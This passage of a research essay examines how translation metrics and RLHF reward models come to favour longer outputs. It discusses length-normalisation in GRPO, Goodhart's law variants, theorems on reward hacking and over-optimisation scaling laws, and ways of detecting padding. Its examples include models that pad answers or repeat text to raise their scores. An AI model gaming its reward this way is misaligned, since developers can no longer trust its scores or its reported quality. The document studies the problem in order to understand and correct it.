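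To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Suppose training raises the average reward from 0 to 0.80 while answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens. If 200-token answers scored 0.75 before training, only 0.05 of the gain comes from anything other than length.

| Preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Gain not due to length | Same, with a stronger drift penalty |
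|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, so 15.1% is the better estimate. On Stack, less than half of the gain came from length, perhaps because the answers were already near the length limit when training began. The method also counts anything that comes with extra length, such as another example or a clearer explanation, as an effect of length, so it doesn't show that the added words were useless.

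Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

1 − |length / L − 1|

The score is highest when an answer has the target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models standing in for human judges compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

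| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as a model fitted to tens of thousands of preferences. The last two rows are evidence that this wasn't simply because the judges favoured longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the versions in those rows wrote more than the length-only version with the drift penalty but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

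These results come from a small, early model and reward models of the same period. Later work lets us distinguish three sources of length: the people or models that judge the answers, how the reward model generalises from their choices, and the formula that turns rewards into training updates.

### Do people and judges choose longer answers?

People choose the longer answer more often than not. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and left out ties. Always picking the longer answer agreed with 65.1% of the votes, and with 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

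We can't tell from these figures whether voters valued length itself, because a longer answer may also be more complete. A stronger test uses pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, systematically favoured long answers even when they were wrong. Language-model judges also seem to give length more weight than people do. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), adjusting one judge-based benchmark for length raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

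### How a slight preference grows

A rater's slight preference for length can have a large effect on the trained model. On WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, or odds of 1.26 to 1. A reward model that learned only this preference would score the longer answer higher by log 1.26, or 0.23 points. In theory, the language model that best balances reward against drift from the original model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the weight on drift. Singhal and colleagues set λ to 0.04, so a 0.23-point difference would multiply the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's by about 300. Real training stops well before reaching this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

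The reward models also linked reward to length more strongly than the choices alone would suggest. Among eight answers to the same question, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models learned little from most of them. The models' confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length was evidently easier to learn than many of the other reasons for people's choices.

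Balancing the data did not always remove the correlation, so the imbalance is probably not the whole cause. For Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09. A language model trained with the resulting reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. For RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. For WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.

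More recent reward models can have the same bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on a public set of conversations and measured how often the models picked the answer people had preferred (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*).

| Reward model built on | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
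| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the second reward model gave it the higher score slightly less than half the time. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs, so relying on length lowers overall accuracy only a little, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of reward against length. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for longer answers. Lengthening a 40-token answer would therefore raise the reward much more than lengthening a 400-token one. This limit comes from the training data and could differ between reward models, whereas METEOR's limit depends on the reference.

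By 2026 the bias had reversed in several leading reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy.

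None of the five models did. An older one based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking concise correct answers over wrong ones, but it usually picked the wordy correct answers. Several newer models did worse with the wordy correct answers, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

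The link between reward and length within a single question also seems weaker now. Among 64 answers to the same question, the five models had an average absolute correlation of 0.10 between reward and length, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023, although the questions and answers were different. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a strong length bias in reward models that score individual reasoning steps.

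### How the training formula changes length

A model can also become wordier when the reward doesn't depend on length at all. In mathematics training, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each group of sampled answers, GRPO gives every token in answer i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then divides by length, as described earlier. Suppose the group has two right and two wrong answers. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

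| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token, dividing by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +1 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Right | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

For one small training step, dividing by length has the same effect as leaving the formula unchanged and scoring each answer by its advantage divided by its length. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the right ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

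*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes dividing by the same constant for every answer, as in the last column. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or wrong. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with both versions. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy.

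The researchers found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the published PPO formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

Sentence-level scoring in translation tuning uses similar arithmetic to GRPO. Both average within each text and then across texts, so a word in a short text counts for more than a word in a long one. Pooling the counts across sentences removes this imbalance in translation, and dividing by a constant instead of the text's length removes it in GRPO.

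Sentence-level scoring changes which translation scores higher, and on balance it favours short ones. In GRPO, by contrast, every right answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and the only change is how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from each answer. GRPO's failure is closer to PRO's monsters than to the wordiness caused by tuning to METEOR, because a better measure of quality wouldn't prevent it.

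Another experiment suggests that the division affects accuracy less than length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, and found the same pattern of performance with ordinary GRPO and the corrected version.

### When is the extra length useful?

Longer answers are often better, so a correlation between reward and length is not necessarily a fault. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to prefer a thorough explanation to a vague one and that users sometimes ask for detail. They doubt that the right correlation between length and preference is zero.

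In reasoning, a model may need the extra words to work out the answer. Accuracy on mathematics problems has often risen with the length of the reasoning during training. In the GRPO experiment, answers also grew along with the reward under the corrected formula, so the division can't explain all of the growth. But neither finding shows that longer reasoning caused the improvement. The same researchers found that when DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for stopping to check its own work, included such checks in its answers, those answers were not necessarily more accurate.

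The value of reasoning also depends on the task. Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. When they made a model reason before following general instructions, its average benchmark score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, though they had also changed the length limit and the batch size. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports that unnecessary calculation on very easy problems often introduced errors and lowered accuracy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, cites an experiment in which modestly reducing the number of reasoning steps often did not reduce success on standard tasks.

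Cutting length indiscriminately can do damage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a strong reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions with open answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

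Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimiser switched to a confident tone, another feature that the reward model scores too highly. A simpler mechanism may have contributed, since phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" take up tokens and a length penalty encourages a model to drop them. Either way, the penalty removed some useful words.

The best evidence about useless length comes from experiments that change length while holding something else fixed. Padding a correct answer shows whether the padding changes a reward model's score. Correcting GRPO's formula shows how much shorter a model's answers can get without becoming less accurate. Neither method can determine how long an answer to an open-ended question should be.

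### BLEU as a reward for chat answers

A reference can indicate how long an answer should be, as it does in translation. Chang and colleagues tried this with BLEU on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. They had other language models write reference answers, then picked whichever of the two competing answers had the higher BLEU score. With five references, these picks agreed with 74.2% of the human votes, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. BLEU's precision and its brevity penalty each did much worse alone.

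They then trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU against a single reference or the reward model's score as the reward. For comparison, they also trained the models to imitate the references. The table gives the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks and the average length in tokens.

| Starting model | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 (947) | 45.9 (554) | 44.6 (686) |
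| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 (1,260) | 36.2 (701) | 33.8 (922) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 (675) | 31.6 (764) | 32.2 (578) |

BLEU came close to the reward model, and on Llama it did slightly better. Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compared 120 pairs of answers from versions of the larger Qwen model without knowing which version had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%.

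Neither reward consistently produced longer answers. Training on BLEU gave longer answers than training on the reward model for both Qwen models, by 24% and 32%, but for Llama, training on the reward model gave answers that were 32% longer. The longest answers came from Qwen models trained only to imitate references, without any reward. The paper doesn't report how long the answers were before training, so we can't tell from the table whether either reward lengthened them. Training also capped answers at 512 tokens, which limited how much longer they could get.

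The choice of reference strongly affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references averaged 670 tokens, more than twice the 300 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on Gemini's references scored 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3, while one trained on Claude's scored 42.4. The 512-token cap may be part of the reason, because BLEU's brevity penalty would lower the score of even a good answer if the reference were longer than the cap. BLEU can hold answers to a certain length, but that length depends on who writes the references.

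### Two names for one kind of tool

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are essentially the same kind of tool. Both give a generated text a score meant to match human judgement. Developers evaluate systems with metrics and train them with reward models, but the translation researchers who trained systems on CometKiwi or MetricX had already used metrics for both.

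Different communities study evaluation metrics and reward models. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann found that citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total. He identified the fields by keywords, so the figure is rough. He also tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark where reward models pick the better of two translations. The table compares its accuracy on the hard examples with that of the two best language models.

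| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The old metric was clearly best in one translation direction and nearly tied for best in another, but it did much worse for translation into English. This supports Gehrmann's complaint that the benchmark's designers should have tested a translation metric, but it doesn't show that metrics are better in general.

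Length is a good example of what researchers may have missed because of the separation. By 2011, the METEOR experiments had shown that a score fitted to human rankings can reward excess words once a system optimises it. Singhal and colleagues note that earlier researchers on preference training had seen answers grow longer but had largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues do cite Murray and Chiang's word reward, which corrects translations that are too short.

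Gehrmann doesn't want the two fields to merge completely. A score that developers train on becomes less reliable as a measure of the result, so they need other scores for evaluation.

### What a source text adds

Translation tuning and preference training are most alike in how they turn people's judgements into a score. Developers fit both METEOR and reward models to human choices between ordinary texts, and an optimiser then searches for high scores among texts unlike those people judged. Both fields also have scores with the opposite bias, which favour shorter text, such as TER in translation and the newer reward models that penalise wordy answers.

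Translation differs from preference training in that the source text indicates roughly how long the output should be. A translator has to convey what the source says and nothing more. Translations of the same sentence may differ in length by 10% or 20%, but a 60-word translation of a 20-word sentence is almost certainly wrong, and a program can detect this from the word counts alone. This is why He and colleagues could reject translations whose length was out of proportion to the source.

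A question such as "Why is the sky blue?" sets no comparable limit on the length of its answer. One sentence may be enough for a child, while a physics student may want a page. An answer three times as long as another could be padded, or it could be the only one that explains the physics. To tell which, someone has to judge whether the extra words help the person who asked, and the reward model was supposed to make that judgement.

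## When does optimising a proxy damage the goal?

Optimising a proxy usually helps at first, because outputs that are bad for the goal also score badly on the proxy. It does damage once the remaining ways to raise the score make the output worse. How much damage it does depends on how soon the score itself starts to fall and which outputs the system can produce.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

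The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Goodhart's law is usually given in a simpler form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Closest translation case |
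|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score | A gain in BLEU that human raters barely notice |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches unusual outputs, where score and goal no longer go together | Overlong output from tuning to METEOR |
| Causal | The optimiser changes something that accompanies quality without causing it | Padding, since complete translations tend to be longer |
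| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | None |

A team that picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), shows the regressional variant. Its players will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much of a gain in score is real when the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution:

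real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a two-point rise in score brings a one-point rise in quality on average. Average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain translations that got worse. Such noise could explain Google's result with GLEU, where BLEU rose but human ratings hardly changed.

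The extremal variant describes METEOR best, because METEOR's designers fitted the metric to ordinary output and the optimiser applied it to much longer output. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that a fitted relationship is roughly right where people observed it and wrong elsewhere.

The causal variant also applies here. Longer translations often score well because they leave less out, but adding words doesn't by itself restore missing content. The small Qwen model that wrote every translation twice is a clearer example, because it raised its MetricX score without changing anything the metric was supposed to measure.

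Adversarial failures require an agent with its own goal. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A phrase-based system has no goal that could conflict with the developer's.

PRO's monsters don't fit any variant well, because BLEU+1 gave them very low scores, as any reader would. A mismatch in verbosity doesn't fit either, because the texts, not the optimisation, change the relationship between score and goal.

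### A small model of length bias

A simple model shows why most of the length errors stayed moderate. Let L be the length of a translation and L* the best length. Suppose quality falls with the square of the distance from L*, and the proxy equals quality plus a bonus of b for each word:

quality = −k · (L − L*)²

proxy = −k · (L − L*)² + b · L

The slope of the proxy is −2k(L − L*) + b. Setting it to zero gives the length that the optimiser will choose:

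L = L* + b/(2k)

Putting this length into the formula for quality gives a loss of k · (b/(2k))², or b²/(4k). With k = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the output is 2.5 words too long and the loss is 0.0625.

The loss is small because quality is nearly flat around its peak. It is also bounded, because the bonus grows in proportion to the number of extra words while the penalty grows with the square of that number and eventually exceeds the bonus. Doubling b, the bonus per extra word, doubles the excess length and quadruples the loss.

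Optimisation can still be worth doing when it overshoots the best length, L*. Suppose L* is 20 words. If the untuned system writes 15 words, its quality is −0.25. Tuning raises the length to 22.5 words and the quality to −0.0625, although stopping at 20 would have been better. If the untuned system writes 19 words, its quality is −0.01, and tuning lowers it to −0.0625. In this model, tuning does net harm only when the system starts closer to the best length than it ends up.

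The result changes if the proxy penalises wrong lengths less than readers do. If a smaller number c replaces k in the proxy, and k stays in the formula for quality, the excess becomes b/(2c) and the loss becomes k · b²/(4c²). The table keeps k at 0.01.

| Bonus per word, b | Penalty in the proxy, c | Extra words | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.25 |
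| 0.05 | 0.001 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

If the bonus per word stays the same, making the proxy's penalty ten times weaker makes the loss a hundred times larger. A small bias is therefore safe only if the proxy penalises large errors strongly enough.

The error can grow without limit only if the proxy never penalises extra length enough to stop the growth and the system can produce output of any length. METEOR does not meet the first condition at α = 0.85, because once there are no more words to match, each extra word only increases the denominator of Fmean. At α = 1, Fmean would equal recall, and useless words at the end of a sentence would not lower the score. The phrase-based systems did not meet the second condition, since their phrase tables limited how many words each source word could yield.

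### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of the things people value. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, more of each is better, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because any resources still spent on it could have been used to raise the proxy.

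One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

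The loss stops there only because this version doesn't let any value go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit under two conditions. First, a large enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible to reach or bad for people. This holds, for example, when attributes give diminishing returns on the resources they use and some technical requirements are met. Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimising any fixed proxy that omits such an attribute then eventually does unlimited harm, whatever algorithm is used.

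Pure recall comes close to being such a proxy for translation, because it omits conciseness. METEOR also gives some weight to precision, so the theorem doesn't predict unlimited padding for it.

The harm also disappears if the optimiser has to keep the attributes that the proxy omits fixed, since every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

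### When is a proxy impossible to game?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, where one scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

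This protection fails when the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point of true reward and none on the proxy. One that cleans only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, averages half a point on each, so it scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a system may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward depends linearly on how often each event occurs, so if the two rewards value any trade-off differently, they will rank some pair of mixed behaviours in opposite orders. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

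The theorem addresses whether a bad trade is possible but does not measure its size. In the length model, a bonus of 0.0001 per word makes the proxy hackable, but optimising the proxy lowers quality by only 0.00000025. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite an experimental study in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

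### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error, and examines whether a penalty on drift from the starting model keeps optimisation safe. The answer depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose an optimiser makes a model produce outputs with a reward of 1,000 once in a thousand answers, which adds about 1 to the average reward. Under one heavy-tailed distribution, such outputs originally had a probability of one in a billion, and the drift is only about 0.01. Under an exponential distribution, their original probability was e^−1000, and the drift is about 1. As the rewards become larger and rarer, the drift in the heavy-tailed case approaches zero, so a drift penalty can't prevent the exploit.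 The average reward can then rise without limit while utility stays at its original level.

By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, utility also grows without limit as developers relax the drift penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, normally distributed errors do little harm, but if the errors have a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise.

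Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have caused 13.35 units of drift and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Their unlimited failure can't occur with BLEU, METEOR or MetricX, whose scores all have a maximum. A maximum limits how much an exploit can raise the score, but not how bad the resulting translation can be. Training on BLEURT reduced BLEU to zero without requiring an enormous BLEURT score.

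The independence assumption is more relevant to length. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of utility but occur only in mediocre outputs. Those errors vary more than utility does, so most of the very high scores belong to mediocre outputs, and strong selection brings average utility back to its starting point. METEOR's errors also depend on the output, since they grow with its length. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed with reward models despite light tails.

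### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and its "gold" score represented the goal. They used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

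They let d be the square root of the drift from the starting model, and fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best of n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the METEOR parameters with the same names. Best of n means reranking n sampled answers. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

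Reranking rarely goes that far, because its drift with n samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, but the system would need about 200 billion samples to do worse than it did before optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing useful.

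Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. They illustrate it with a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and mention that optimised models in their other experiments wrote very long answers. But the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. If it and the smaller models both score long answers too highly, the experiment will not detect that error.

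Later work supports the general shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. Adding a length correction didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so these models also exploited features other than length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons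 would raise it by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards are independent and normally distributed. In that model, drift should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. The experiments used selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning instead of full training, and they again involved no human judges.

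Improving the reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward models that reason more before scoring are not always harder to exploit, and each round of retraining on new feedback helps less than the last.

### Which translation failures are proxy gaming?

Researchers define proxy gaming in different ways. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories, from following the letter of a specification while violating its intent to tampering with the reward itself. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse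 and colleagues.

Defining damage by comparing the result with the starting point doesn't classify the translation cases well. Taken literally, that definition would include PRO's monsters, because the run that Nakov and colleagues plotted never beat the default weights. But the proxy also fell in that run. The definition might also exclude METEOR, because the experiments compared METEOR-tuned systems with BLEU-tuned ones, and both may be better than an untuned system.

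A better test is whether the change that raises the score also makes the output worse.

| Cause | Case | What happened to the optimised score | Proxy gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric overvalues recall | Tuning to METEOR | Some useless words raised it | Yes, in part |
| Poor sentence-level version of a sound metric | PRO with BLEU+1 | It rose while corpus-level BLEU fell | Yes, mildly |
| Optimiser fails at its own objective | PRO's monsters | It collapsed | No |
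| Tuning data with a different verbosity | MERT on mismatched texts | It rose, and the length was right for the tuning references | No |

METEOR passes the test when seven extra words bring one extra match and a higher Fmean. But some of the excess length did not raise the score. When He and Way removed part of it for Chinese–English, the score on the original METEOR rose slightly. That part was there because the metric gave outputs of different lengths nearly the same score and the search was imperfect.

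PRO's short output is a milder case. The system did what its objective rewarded, which lowered its corpus-level BLEU. But corpus-level BLEU is itself a proxy, so harm to readers is unproven.

The monsters fail the test because they lowered the score that PRO was supposed to raise. At most, PRO over-optimised its ranking task, which is a different proxy.

Verbosity is the hardest case to classify. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a limited sample as the proxy. A verbosity mismatch also produces a good score on the tuning set and a worse one elsewhere. But overfitting shrinks as the tuning set grows, whereas adding more texts by the same wordy translators would leave the mismatch in place. The mismatch arises because the optimiser learns the wrong style for the new text, not because it exploits a flaw in the score.

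"Gaming" a metric means that the score improves without a matching improvement in the goal. It requires no intent from the system, and a single word-count weight can produce it.

### Do a dozen weights tell us anything about capable systems?

A phrase-based system has about a dozen weights and can only recombine phrases from a table, so a sceptic could reasonably say that its failures reveal little about systems that write software or plan over many steps.

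Good evidence supports this objection. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. More possible behaviours also mean more possible exploits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an extreme case in which, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises over a large enough space of outcomes will very probably cause a catastrophe. If so, the modest errors of old translation systems are no reason to expect modest errors from newer ones.

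Small systems could also exaggerate the length problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. A good translator also gains less from padding. With a 20-word reference and 12 matches, METEOR at α = 0.85 rewards any extra word with more than a 9% chance of matching, and eight reference words are still unmatched. With 18 matches, the chance must exceed 13.5%, and only two reference words remain unmatched.

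The argument about METEOR, however, depends on the metric's formula, not on the system's size. Any system that can add words likely enough to match the reference can raise its Fmean. If a larger system can produce everything a smaller one can, its maximum score is at least as high, so extra capability does not remove the flaw. Neural translators and language models with billions of parameters have also padded their output when doing so raised their reward.

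There is little direct evidence on how model size affects over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same drift from the starting model for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that larger models always exploit a proxy more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

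Small translation systems are useful for finding flaws in a score because researchers can change the metric, the optimiser or the data separately and see which one matters. They are a poor guide to which flaw a more capable system will exploit first, or to what extent. They also provide no evidence about deliberate deception. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate a reward model, which a phrase-based system cannot do.

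## How can a length exploit be detected and corrected?

Developers can detect most length exploits by counting words and checking how the score changes when they pad or trim a translation. A second metric helps if it does not share the first one's bias, and human judges can check both metrics. Correcting the exploits is harder because each remedy relies on an assumption that can fail, and some remedies have created new exploits.

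### Counting words

The length ratio of a whole test set can hide errors that cancel out. In this invented example, the overall ratio is perfect.

| Source length | Reference words | Output words | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 words | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1.20 |
| 11–30 words | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 |
| Over 30 words | 8,000 | 7,500 | 0.94 |
| All | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 |

The system pads short sentences and drops words from long ones. To detect this, sentences should be grouped by source length rather than reference length. A group of short references would include many whose translators happened to be brief, so even a sound system would look wordy there.

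An average can also hide a few extreme outputs. If every reference has 20 words, 95 translations have 19 and five have 39, the overall ratio is again 1.00. Counting the sentences whose own ratio falls outside a plausible range would reveal the five. Neither check identifies the cause. As explained earlier, that requires comparing the system with a baseline tuned to another metric on the same data.

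### Padding and trimming a fixed translation

Word counts reveal a length exploit only after optimisation has produced it. A developer can look for one earlier by changing the length of a single translation and scoring each version against the same reference.

Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much", and the system's translation is "the committee rejected the plan because it was too expensive". The last two columns give METEOR's Fmean, with all words weighted equally and only identical words matching.

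| Version | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | Fmean, α = 0.85 | Fmean, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trimmed: "the committee rejected the plan" | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Filler: adds "as everyone already knows" | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Guesses: "the committee rejected the plan or proposal because it was or cost too expensive or much" | 16 | 10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

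Cutting the second half of the translation raises precision, so a system optimised on precision would produce translations that are too short. Filler doesn't lower recall, which reaches its maximum when the translation lists alternative wordings.

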